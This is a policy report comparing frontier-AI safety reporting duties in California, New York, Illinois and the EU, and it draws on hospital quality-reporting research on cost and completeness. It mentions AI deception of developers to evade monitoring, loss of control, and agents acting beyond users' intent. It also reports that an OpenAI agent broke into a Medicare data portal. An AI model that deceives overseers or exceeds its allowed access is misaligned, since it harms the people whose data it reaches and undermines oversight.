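# How many safety measures AI developers should be required to report

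## What AI developers must report now, and how to count it

A mandatory reporting system legally requires every member of a group to give certain information to an authority or the public at certain times. Hospitals, airlines and chemical plants have worked under such systems for decades. Developers of the most capable AI models have been subject to one since January 2026, when a California law took effect. A New York law follows on 1 January 2027, an Illinois law takes effect in stages from the same day, and the European Union has its own rules under the AI Act. Few companies are big enough to fall under these laws, and the ones named most often are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

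In each case the developer, the company that trains the model, does the reporting, and most of what outsiders learn is the company's own account of itself. The report may go to a state office that keeps it confidential, or it may be published online. Each item that legislators require can reveal something but takes the company work to report, so they have to limit the list. It is surprisingly hard to say how many items they have required so far.

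### What the reports are for

How much a law must require developers to report depends on how officials plan to use the information. They may want to issue warnings, compare companies, enforce rules, or learn from what went wrong, and they usually want to do all four.

A warning needs to contain little information. An official who hears that a developer has lost control of a model wants to know what happened, when, and whom to call, and a long list of other questions would only delay the warning. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, includes timely warning of emerging risks in its opening list of findings.

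Comparing developers requires stricter reporting, but not longer reports. To tell whether one developer has more incidents than another, or tests its models more rigorously, an official needs every developer to answer the same questions under the same definitions. A few precise questions serve this purpose better than many vague ones. California's legislators found that not all developers were voluntarily reporting consistently and sufficiently, and concluded that the state needed mandatory, "standardized, and objective" reporting.

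Enforcement requires a promise and a way to tell whether the company kept it. In California, a large developer must publish its own safety rules, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Vague rules are hard to violate, so enforcement is a reason to require detail.

Reporting that is meant to support learning requires the most information. A single field on a form can seldom capture the cause of an accident, and an investigator wants to know the chain of events, which safeguards failed and what the company changed afterwards. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes learning as central to SB 53, which starts with structured transparency and uses it to build the evidence for later regulation.

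A notice due within 24 hours cannot include an analysis that takes two months, so legislators with several purposes end up requiring several reports. This accounts for part of any count of required reports.

### The terms

A *measure* is a defined quantity or fact that every reporter must state in the same form, so that others can compare the answers. In a hospital, the number of hours between a patient's arrival with a broken hip and the operation is a measure. A *data field* is a single entry on a reporting form, and one measure may need several. The hip measure needs at least the time of arrival and the time of surgery, and probably a code to show that the hip was broken. Ten measures may need forty fields, so two people arguing about the length of a form may be counting different things.

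A *core set* is a short list of measures that every developer must report. A *triggered report* is due only when a stated event occurs, such as a serious incident or the release of a new model. A *standing report* is due on set dates. A *narrative report*, such as a risk assessment, is prose with no fixed format. A report can be both triggered and narrative, as most incident reports are.

The choice between requiring a measure and requiring a narrative is a version of an older one in regulation, between specific rules and broad principles. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but are harder to enforce. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, they recommend starting mostly with principles,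 under close oversight, and moving toward rules as regulators gain expertise. They assume, among other things, that the risks are still poorly understood and that regulators know less than the companies do. Anyone who rejects these assumptions should want more rules sooner. Applied to reporting, their argument favors narratives now and measures later. The American state laws look much like that, though perhaps not by design.

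"Complete" has three meanings in this field. Suppose a hospital operated on 200 broken hips last year and had to send a registry (a body that collects the same data on the same kind of patient from many hospitals) a form with ten entries for each. It sent 180 forms. *Case completeness* is the share of reportable cases that the hospital reported, which is 180 out of 200, or 90 percent. *Field completeness* is the share of entries filled in on the forms it sent. Staff filled in 1,710 of 1,800, or 95 percent. *Coverage* is the share of the risks of concern that the form has questions about. If surgeons worry about eight complications and the form has questions about four, coverage is 50 percent, even if the hospital reports every patient and fills in every entry.

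The registry can calculate field completeness from the forms it holds. To calculate case completeness, it needs another source, such as the hospital's admission records, because it has no forms for the missing twenty patients. Similarly, an AI regulator who receives two flawless incident reports cannot tell from them whether there were two incidents or ten.

The word "audit" also has more than one meaning. A *clinical audit* compares patients' care with a stated standard, and a hospital's own doctors can do it. A *verification audit* is an independent check that reported information is true and complete. Illinois legislators meant something close to a verification audit when they wrote an audit into their AI law.

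### The core that three states share

California wrote its law first, and New York and Illinois copied most of the text. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York's governor signed her state's law on 19 December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed an amendment that brought it closer to California's, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois's governor signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026).

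All three laws use the same thresholds. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

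The laws concern catastrophic risk, which has a narrow legal meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, with no meaningful human oversight;
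- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The risk reports don't cover anything outside that definition, such as fraud that a person commits with a model's help. The definition therefore limits coverage before anyone chooses which items to include.

Four duties make up the shared core. The longest is the frontier AI framework, a document that a large developer publishes on its website, follows, and reviews at least once a year. It must cover ten topics:

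1. how the company uses national and international standards and industry practice;
2. how it sets and assesses the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. what mitigations it applies;
4. how it reviews them before a release or extensive internal use;
5. how it uses third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. when it revises the framework;
7. how it protects the weights of unreleased models, the numerical parameters that make up a trained system;
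8. how it identifies and responds to incidents;
9. what internal governance makes sure that all this happens;
10. how it manages the risk from its own internal use of its models.

If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A frontier developer of any size must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. The report has seven basic items, none of them about danger: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add four summaries, covering its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to meet its framework.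 It may put all eleven items in a larger document such as a system card, the technical description that a company publishes with a model.

A large developer must also send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Because the requirement covers "any assessment", a company that assessed little in a quarter would seem to have little to summarise, although its framework must describe how it assesses this risk.

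The incident report is the fourth duty, and again developers of every size owe it. Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or copying or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

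Only deception by the model can qualify for reporting before anyone or anything has been harmed. The reporting form has four entries: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short, plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

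The penalty clauses for these duties cover only large developers. A small frontier developer must still provide its seven release items and report incidents, but it faces no comparable fine if it fails to do so.

### Where the states differ

In California, developers send their incident reports and quarterly summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, and they must normally report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule for its quarterly summaries by notifying the office in writing. New York's office and the Illinois agency must agree to any such change.

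New York requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has. A long investigation therefore does not obviously extend the deadline. The reports go to a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) notes, citing the office's website, that a 24-hour emergency notice does not replace the 72-hour report, so a developer must file both for a grave incident.

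New York also requires large developers to register. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which lists four items: the company's identity and trading names, its addresses, its principal owners, and three contact persons. The company must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the information materially changes or the model has a new owner, and must pay a share of the office's running costs. The state opened its portal on 10 November 2026. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the department wants registrations by 1 January 2027 and has set quarterly deadlines for the internal-use summaries. A week after the portal opened, New York's Attorney General announced a unit for AI enforcement.

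The two laws also have smaller differences in whom they cover and what they require. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York exempts universities and covers only models with some connection to the state, while California set no such limit. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organisation METR, read New York's law as requiring a more detailed framework. The difference comes from the wording, which requires a developer in New York to describe "in detail" how it handles the ten topics and one in California to describe how it "approaches" them.

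A clause near the end of New York's law lets DIGIT consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as providing information after an incident. Officials can therefore lengthen the legislators' starting list without a new statute.

Illinois has the longest list. It took over the disclosure statement, with yearly renewal in place of New York's two years, and the 72-hour deadline, with reports going to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It also added an outside audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this the most significant difference, since neither California nor New York requires one. Each year a large developer hires an independent third party, which writes a report with seven elements:

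- whether the company substantially complied;
- any material deviations, with explanations and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls;
- the personnel who took part in the audit;
- conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them;
- the method and the information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature.

Within 30 days of receiving it, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

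The audit covers the section of the Act on the framework, release reports and quarterly summaries, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor will still look at how the company identifies incidents, because the framework has to cover that. The Act doesn't require her to check whether the company reported every incident, so that is the check the audit is least certain to include.

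Under the Illinois Act, the disclosure statement requirement starts at the beginning of 2027 and the framework requirement on 1 January 2028. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The release report has no date of its own, and its four risk summaries presuppose a framework, so it is unclear how much of the report Illinois can expect in 2027. News coverage has blurred these dates, with The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) giving the start of 2027 for the whole law.

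### Europe, and the place left for a federal rule

The European Union's rules cover models trained with less compute than American rules do, and they define incidents more broadly. As Kodama and Chen summarise it, the safety requirements of the AI Act bind every company that used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model deployed in the EU, a tenth of the American threshold, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes steps a company can take to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the signatories to its safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign and has to show compliance by other adequate means. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company in that position may get more requests for information because the AI Office knows less about what it does, so the number of questions it will face isn't fixed. Signatories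 have had to follow the Code since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026.

The Code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to the AI Office, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must then send intermediate reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The reports include a root-cause analysis, the chain of events, any patterns from monitoring after release, and corrective measures that the company took or recommends. This detail makes them better suited to learning from incidents than the American forms, whose four entries suit a warning.

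The definitions treat the theft of a model's weights differently. In Europe, the theft itself is reportable within five days. In California, New York and Illinois, a developer must file an incident report about the theft only if someone is hurt or a catastrophic risk materializes. The lists of risks also differ. The Code includes harmful manipulation, which the three states omit. The states include crimes a model commits autonomously, such as theft and extortion, which the Code does not list separately.

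Mondaq describes New York's law as in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace state laws with one federal statute. California, New York and Illinois all let developers meet some of their state duties by following a federal rule that is at least substantially equivalent. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that this option covers only incident reports in California and New York. The Illinois option is broader, but the federal rule must also match the state's requirements on risk assessment and outside audits. A developer that used the option in New York would still have to send DIGIT copies of its federal incident reports.

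### Counting the duties

A large developer has the following duties, with the number of items in each in brackets. An "item" here is an entry that the law lists separately.

| Law | Standing reports (items) | Triggered reports (items) | Reports with narrative in them | All listed items | Measures, generously counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 2 (11) | 4 (15) | 5 | 26 | 5 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 3 (15) | 4 (15) | 5 | 30 | 5 |
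| Illinois, SB 315, from 2028 | 4 (22) | 4 (15) | 6 | 37 | 6 |
| EU Code of Practice, incident duties only | not counted | 3 (4) | 3 | 4 | 0 |

California requires two standing reports: the framework, which covers ten topics, and the quarterly summary, which counts as one item. Specific events trigger the others, which are the release report (eleven items), the incident report (four), the 24-hour notice, and the revised framework with its justification. The law lists no separate contents for the notice or the justification. New York adds a disclosure statement, and Illinois adds that statement and an audit report. The European row is a minimum count because it leaves out any documents that the Code's provisions on model evaluation, security and risk management call for, so it doesn't show that Europe requires less.

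Other ways of counting give very different totals. California requires six documents from a large developer, or 26 items if each listed item is counted separately. A small frontier developer owes only eleven of those items, seven at a release and four after an incident. Counting data fields would give a larger total still, but nobody can determine it because most items have no form. Where a form does exist, one item can require several fields. New York's single item on contact persons, for example, needs three names and three sets of contact details, which makes at least six fields.

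How often a developer must report affects the total more than the length of the list does. Suppose that in one year a large developer in California has no incidents, publishes its framework once (10 items), files four quarterly summaries (4 items) and releases three models (33 items). It answers 47 items. If it releases twelve new or substantially modified models instead, it answers 146. Much of the text will carry over from one release to the next, so the work does not grow in proportion. But deciding what counts as a substantial modification changes the total more than most amendments to the list would, and each developer describes in its own framework how it decides this.

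Overlap between the states' laws has a similar effect. The three laws list 93 items in total, but California's 26 recur almost word for word in the other two, so a company subject to all three faces only 37 distinct items. One published framework can in principle serve all three states if the company writes it to New York's standard of detail. The confidential filings are harder to combine because each goes to a different office, and the deadlines for incident reports differ.

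Very few of these items are measures. Five of California's 26 come close: the release date, the languages, the kinds of output, the date of an incident, and the yes-or-no entry on internal use. Illinois adds a sixth, the auditor's finding on whether the company substantially complied. Web addresses, owners and contact persons are also comparable facts, but the table leaves them out because they only identify the reporter. None of the six is a quantity or shows how dangerous a model is or how well its safeguards worked.

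For the items that do concern danger, developers report prose rather than numbers. Each developer summarises its risk assessments against capability thresholds it has defined itself, so two companies can both report that a model stayed below the threshold and mean different things. According to an analysis of SB 53 for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures, and developers explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage the risks. Illinois requires the risk summaries in machine-readable form, which will make them easier to collect but not easier to compare. Developers could easily report the extent of outside evaluators' involvement as a number of evaluators or days of access, but none of the three states has specified a unit.

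On the strict definition, then, the three states have no core set of safety measures. The one real quantity an official can get from the system is the number of incident reports each developer files in a year. Because the states have set such a high threshold for reporting, that number will probably be zero for most developers in most years, and an official can't tell from a zero whether there were no incidents or they went unreported.

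## What an added measure costs, and what it does to completeness

Requiring more measures would give developers more work and might lead them to report every measure less carefully. Researchers have studied both effects in hospitals, some of which report well over a hundred measures a year. Figures for AI companies are scarce, so this report uses the hospital figures as a guide, though some apply to AI companies better than others.

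### What 162 measures cost one hospital

In *The Volume and Cost of Quality Metric Reporting*, Saraswathula and colleagues (2023) calculated what Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore spent in 2018 on reporting the quality of its inpatient care for adults. They counted the measures the hospital sent to government bodies and independent rating organisations, interviewed the staff who prepared them, and converted the staff's hours into dollars. They excluded spending on improving care, so the total covers only reporting.

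Johns Hopkins, a single large teaching hospital, reported 162 measures. The work took 108,478 person-hours, roughly a year's work for 54 people, and cost about $5.04 million in 2022 dollars. Vendors charged about $600,000 more. Spread evenly, the staff time comes to about 670 hours and $31,100 per measure. The hospital's total is not unusual. *Healthcare-associated infections and conditions in the era of digital measurement* cites preliminary results from a survey of 20 health systems, each of which used the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time employees for measurement.

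The cost of a measure depended heavily on the source of its data. Johns Hopkins derived 96 of its measures from insurance claims, at $37,554 each per year. For another 26, staff read patients' charts and copied out the answers, at $33,871 each. Software drew four electronic measures from the hospital's records at $1,902 each, about a twentieth of the cost of the claims-based ones. Saraswathula and colleagues had not expected the claims-based measures to be the most expensive. A hospital has to produce the claims anyway to get paid, so reusing them would seem cheap.

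If the hospital could have switched ten claims-based measures to electronic collection at that price, it would have saved about $357,000 a year. Dropping the ten would have saved $376,000. A regulator might therefore reduce the burden almost as much by changing where the data come from as by requiring fewer measures. But the four electronic measures may have been the easiest to automate, in which case the next ten would cost more.

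A short list of measures can also be burdensome to report. Australia has required its roughly 2,700 residential aged care homes to report on quality since 2019, and from July 2021 they had to report eight indicators, such as falls, pressure injuries and weight loss. Inacio, Eshetie and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and safety in residential aged care*, judged the burden high. Staff collect the data by hand and need a good deal of training, and many of them soon leave. The reviewers suggested taking some of the data from the homes' own care management software or from existing national collections.

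Dividing a total by the number of measures also gives a poor idea of what one more would add to it, because the same work can serve several measures. *How to limit the burden of data collection for Quality Indicators* (Corriol, Daucourt and colleagues, 2008) describes a test of four record-keeping indicators, such as the share of discharge letters sent within eight days. The test took place in 36 volunteer French hospitals as part of the national COMPAQH project. The team used a single sample of about 80 patient records for all four indicators instead of drawing a new sample for each.

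Collecting the data for four indicators took 8.5 days per hospital. Drawing the sample took half a day, fetching the records from the archives two days, reading them four, typing in the data one and checking it one. Drawing the sample and fetching the records would have taken about as long for one indicator as for four. If the other six days divide evenly among the indicators, a single indicator would have taken about four days and each further one a day and a half. Corriol and colleagues thought that hospitals could cut the total for all four to 4.5 days by collecting the data during treatment and entering it straight into a computer.

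### What carries over to AI developers

Financial cost is the part of the Johns Hopkins example that applies least to AI developers. The American state laws count a developer as large if its revenue exceeds $500 million, and Johns Hopkins's total cost, including vendors, would be about 1.1 percent of that. For a company with revenue in the tens of billions, it would be negligible.

People who can do the work are harder to find. *The use of outcome data from quality registries to learn and improve* cites two studies which found that healthcare professionals in the Netherlands spend almost an hour of each working day registering quality indicators. At an AI developer, the person best able to say whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen is probably the one who ran the test, and writing it up for several state offices delays her next one. Hiring solves this only slowly. The time she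 needs also depends on the data source. A number that the developer's systems already log, such as how many test runs it made, should take her very little time. A measure that requires her to read and judge thousands of transcripts would be like reading charts by hand.

American officials tried to estimate the hours in 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) for companies that had run, or planned to run within six months, a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, and for owners of very large computing clusters. They would have notified the bureau every quarter and then answered its questions within 30 days. The questions would have covered four topics:

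- training activities and their security;
- who held the model weights and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws;
- anything else that bore on safety, reliability or national security.

The bureau estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents combined, and thought that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the bureau finalized the rule.

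With 15 companies, the estimate comes to about 333 hours each per year, or half the time Johns Hopkins spent on one average measure. The two figures probably don't describe the same kind of work. The bureau didn't break down its total, which looks plausible if it covers writing down answers a company already has, but much too low if it includes finding them. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, told the bureau that quarterly reports were too heavy a burden and asked for one or two a year, with 60 days for follow-up answers. The objection is unsurprising, since some of its members would have had to file the reports.

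Testing can cost far more than reporting. If a developer has to report the result of a test it already runs, someone has to write the result down. If it has to run a new test, it needs staff to check the results and computing time that it could otherwise use to train or run models. California, New York and Illinois mostly avoid imposing this cost because they ask for summaries of assessments that companies have chosen to make. They would start to impose it if they specified a common test to make results comparable.

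In 2026, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for cases in which its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, did things their users had not intended, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Its models were reviewing about 50 petabytes of data on some 7,000 GPUs, the chips that run them. Ten days of this cost about as much as a year of staff time on all 162 measures at Johns Hopkins. Searching old logs is a different job from testing a new model, so the figure doesn't show what an evaluation would cost. But a developer would have to do a similar search to honestly report the number of such cases in a year, even though that number would fill only one field on a form.

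An added measure can also delay a model's release if the report is due by then. A two-week test adds two weeks if the developer can run it only on the finished model, after everything else, but no time if it can run alongside other tests. A regulator could let developers file the result a month later, which would avoid the delay but remove any chance of a warning before the public gets the model.

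Somebody also has to read the reports, and an answer that nobody reads costs the developer just as much to prepare. An earlier version of SB 53 gave this job to California's Department of Justice. According to an analysis for the state Legislature, the department expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight posts and outside consultants to review incident reports, investigate, publish and enforce. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites an estimate that the federal cybersecurity agency CISA will spend billions of dollars over ten years on administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents, which come from a far larger group of organisations. It argues that the benefits probably far exceed this cost, and that clear criteria for what to submit make each report cheaper to investigate. CCIA raised the same concern against the 2024 rule, warning that the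 bureau would have to review large amounts of broad information quickly.

### How small gaps add up

Suppose a company fills in each field on a form with probability *p*, independently of the other fields. The chance that it fills in all *k* fields is then *p*ᵏ, which shrinks as *k* grows, so even a careful company will often miss something on a long form.

| Fields on the form | Complete forms if *p* = 90% | Complete forms if *p* = 98% | Complete forms if *p* = 99.5% |
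|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 82% | 95% |
| 26 | 6% | 59% | 88% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 36% | 78% |

Field completeness is the same within each column. At 98 percent, 50-field forms average one gap each, and 10-field forms average one gap in every five forms. To get 82 percent of 50-field forms fully complete, companies would have to fill in each field 99.6 percent of the time.

Whether this matters depends on how the official uses the answers. If she looks at one measure at a time, she has 98 percent of the answers whichever form she uses. But if she needs several answers together, one blank can make a developer's record unusable. For example, she might want to compare developers' incident numbers after adjusting for how many people use each model and how closely the developer monitors them. She could not include a developer that had left any of these three measures blank.

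The formula goes wrong because gaps are not independent. A reporter with no suitable software, or no one in charge of the form, will miss many fields at once, while a well-organised one misses none. Romania's health authorities piloted a set of quality indicators in six hospitals over two months. *Developing and piloting a set of quality-of-care indicators for Romanian public hospitals* reports that the hospitals supplied 235 of 260 possible entries, or 90 percent. If the gaps had been independent, a hospital with 45 entries to fill in would have had about a 1 percent chance of completing them all. Two of the six hospitals completed all of theirs, and the other four had all 25 gaps between them.

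When gaps cluster like this, more reports are complete than the formula predicts, but the incomplete ones have more blank fields. This is a problem for a regulator with very few reporters. If one of five developers leaves half its fields blank and the others leave none, field completeness is 90 percent and four of the five reports are complete, but the regulator knows little about a fifth of the industry.

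Deliberate gaps do more damage than accidental ones. Suppose a developer runs 100 safety tests and its model fails ten. If the developer loses ten results at random, it will probably lose about one failure, and the remaining 90 results will still show a failure rate of about 10 percent. If it withholds the ten failures, the remaining results will show a failure rate of zero. Field completeness is 90 percent in both cases. Statisticians can estimate missing answers from the ones they have, but *Questionnaires in clinical trials* warns that no method of analysis can be expected to overcome the problem completely. Companies that compete with each other have commercial reasons to leave some fields blank, so a regulator can't assume the gaps are accidental.

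A complete report can still be inaccurate. For *Are performance indicators used for hospital quality management*, Botje, ten Asbroek and colleagues (2016) interviewed 72 doctors, nurses and managers at 14 Dutch hospitals in 2012. At the time, Dutch hospitals had to report about 62 indicators to the health inspectorate and about 115 to a public transparency programme, plus further sets for each insurer, and they calculated the scores themselves. Some had reported 100 percent compliance on certain indicators without calculating anything, because they had a protocol for the treatment. One hospital had reported an estimated 100 percent for giving antibiotics before surgery, but when its staff started to measure, the figure was 50 percent. They then improved their procedures and reached about 90 percent. This is a good reason to have the measure, but it also shows why unchecked answers shouldn't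 be trusted.

### Whether longer lists get worse answers

The table holds *p* constant as the form grows. If people tire of long forms, *p* falls as *k* rises, and the losses are greater than the table shows. Some of the Dutch doctors described something similar. They felt that each minute of administration left a minute less for patients, so they kept less complete records. Interviews can't show how common this was, or whether a shorter list would have changed it.

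Most experiments on length have used questionnaires for patients and the public. *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires* pools 72 trials with 84,954 participants and finds that a shorter postal questionnaire raised the odds of a reply by 58 percent. If half of the recipients returned the long version, about 61 percent would return the short one. The results varied greatly between trials, so the average is a poor guide to any particular form. In one further trial, a double postcard got far fewer replies than a full page. People may take a very short form to be unimportant, a possibility that *Shortening a survey and using alternative forms of prenotification* discusses.

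The effect is smaller among people who have already agreed to take part in a study. *Strategies to improve retention in randomised trials* combines five trials and finds that people were 4 percent more likely to reply when the questionnaire was short, a difference that could be due to chance. *Impact of Length or Relevance of Questionnaires on Attrition in Online Trials* describes an experiment in which researchers gave participants 10, 23 or 34 questions on top of the main ones. The longer sets lowered follow-up by no more than about 2 percent. This is mildly reassuring for a legislator who wants to add items to an existing form, which is much the same situation. But everyone in the experiment had to answer the main questions, so it couldn't show how many replies were lost because of the form as a whole.

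People who start a long form may not finish it. In a survey of hospital patients, *Implications for Electronic Surveys in Inpatient Settings* reports that about as many started the version with 174 questions as the one with 111, but 65.7 percent of those with the longer version gave up before the end, compared with 20.2 percent of those with the shorter one. The response rate alone would not have shown this difference. The study was cross-sectional, so the groups may have differed in other ways. A randomised comparison in stroke patients, cited in *Validation of the English and Chinese versions of the Quick-FLIC*, also found that the shorter questionnaire produced more replies and more complete data.

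We can learn little from this about companies that are legally required to report. A patient can throw the questionnaire away, but a large developer in California risks a fine if it files nothing. It will therefore file something, and if a longer list does harm, it will do so by making the company's answers less careful. A regulator can send back a form with blanks in it. The 2024 federal proposal would have given companies 14 days to complete the form, with repeated demands until they did. Sending a form back can get the blanks filled in, but it doesn't prevent vague or invented answers.

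COMPAQH comes somewhat closer, because its subjects were organisations. The researchers shortened one indicator from 16 items to 10 after a working group found that some items were hard to collect. Pairs of assistants then read the same records separately, and their agreement ranged from 0.59 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The shorter list also revealed differences between hospitals, so collecting less data can still produce useful comparisons. The share of discharge letters sent on time ranged from 24 percent at the worst hospital to 96 percent at the best.

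This doesn't show that shortening the list improved the answers, because all 36 hospitals used the short version. The hospitals had also volunteered, and trained research assistants collected the data instead of the hospitals' own staff. The most common problem the assistants recorded was that hospital staff misunderstood the indicator, which can happen just as easily with a short list.

The claim that longer lists lower the quality of mandatory reports therefore rests mostly on common sense and on evidence about volunteers. It may well be right, but these studies do not show at what number of measures answers start to get worse. *Maximising response to postal questionnaires* concludes that the evidence is insufficient to name a best length even for questionnaires in health research.

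### Events that never reach a form

The best evidence on case completeness comes from the inspector general of the US health department, who independently identified cases of harm to hospital patients and then asked the hospitals what they had recorded. The first sample covered patients discharged in October 2008. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* found that the hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured about 14 percent of the events. Staff had not considered another 61 percent reportable, and they had not reported the remaining 25 percent even though they commonly reported events of that kind.

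The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals answered questions about 266 events and had failed to capture 49 percent of them. For another 16 percent the answer was unclear, which leaves 94 events that they had definitely captured. This result is not comparable with the earlier 14 percent, because the second study also counted events that hospitals had found in other ways, such as reviews of medical records. Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary harm.

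Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside authority, and hospitals reported five of those, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. If hospitals captured reportable events at the same rate as other events, authorities were told about between 12 and 17 percent of the events they should have been. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 15 cases.

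Staff did not consider 46 percent of the missed events to be harm, and another 18 percent were of a kind the hospital did not usually record. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes much of this to narrow definitions of harm, and recommends that federal agencies align the definitions and create a common classification. The length of the form does not seem to have been the main problem, since a shorter form would not help staff who think there is nothing to report.

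AI developers have at least as much room for interpretation. They have to decide whether a model's deception of its own developer shows "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and sensible people could disagree. The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how hard it looks for them. After searching old logs, OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and a developer that had not searched would have had far fewer to report. A simple count of incidents would make the more diligent company look worse. The inspector general could correct for this in hospitals because patients' records gave a second source, but for an AI model the second source is usually the developer's own logs.

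### A known event, reported late

A developer may report an event late even after finding it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from documents that the government tabled in parliament. The break-in happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it internally by 12 August, and the company emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September.

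Discovery therefore took up to 54 days, and the company told the agency at least 29 days after that. Australia did not require companies to report AI incidents, so OpenAI missed no deadline for reporting one. Counted from 12 August, a 15-day limit like California's would have ended on 27 August, and a 72-hour limit like New York's on 15 August. Probably neither state's law would have applied, because nobody was hurt.

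OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the second delay to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted those affected, and had since learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company as saying, similarly, that it had been validating and investigating the facts. No official form was involved, so the case can't show that a long form causes delay. But it does suggest that a first notice should ask only for what a developer knows on the day, with the rest to follow, because a developer that owes a full account from the start has a defensible reason to wait until it has one.

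The government caused some of the delay after 10 September. OpenAI had written to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff first saw the message about 36 hours later, during a daily check. They confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach might never have come to light without the email.

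Services Australia has been slow to report data breaches despite a legal time limit. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 breaches that the agency reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. The agency reported 117 of them 50 days or more after becoming aware of them, although the law allows 30 days to assess a breach.

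## How clinical registries keep their lists short

Ten national audits compare how well hospitals in England and Wales treat cancer. Each aims to use at most ten measures, and the audit teams kept the lists short by rejecting most of the possible candidates. Hospitals enter no data specially for the audits, because the teams use records that hospitals already have to send to a national body.

### From a patient's record to a published comparison

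NHS England and the Welsh Government pay for the cancer audits. The Healthcare Quality Improvement Partnership (HQIP), led by the medical royal colleges and the Royal College of Nursing, commissions them and manages the contracts. The National Cancer Audit Collaborating Centre (NATCAN), at the Royal College of Surgeons of England, carries them out. Cancer is only part of HQIP's programme. *Changes in the Delivery of National Clinical Audits* (Smith, 2026) lists 33 audits, reviews and databases, on subjects from stroke to child deaths.

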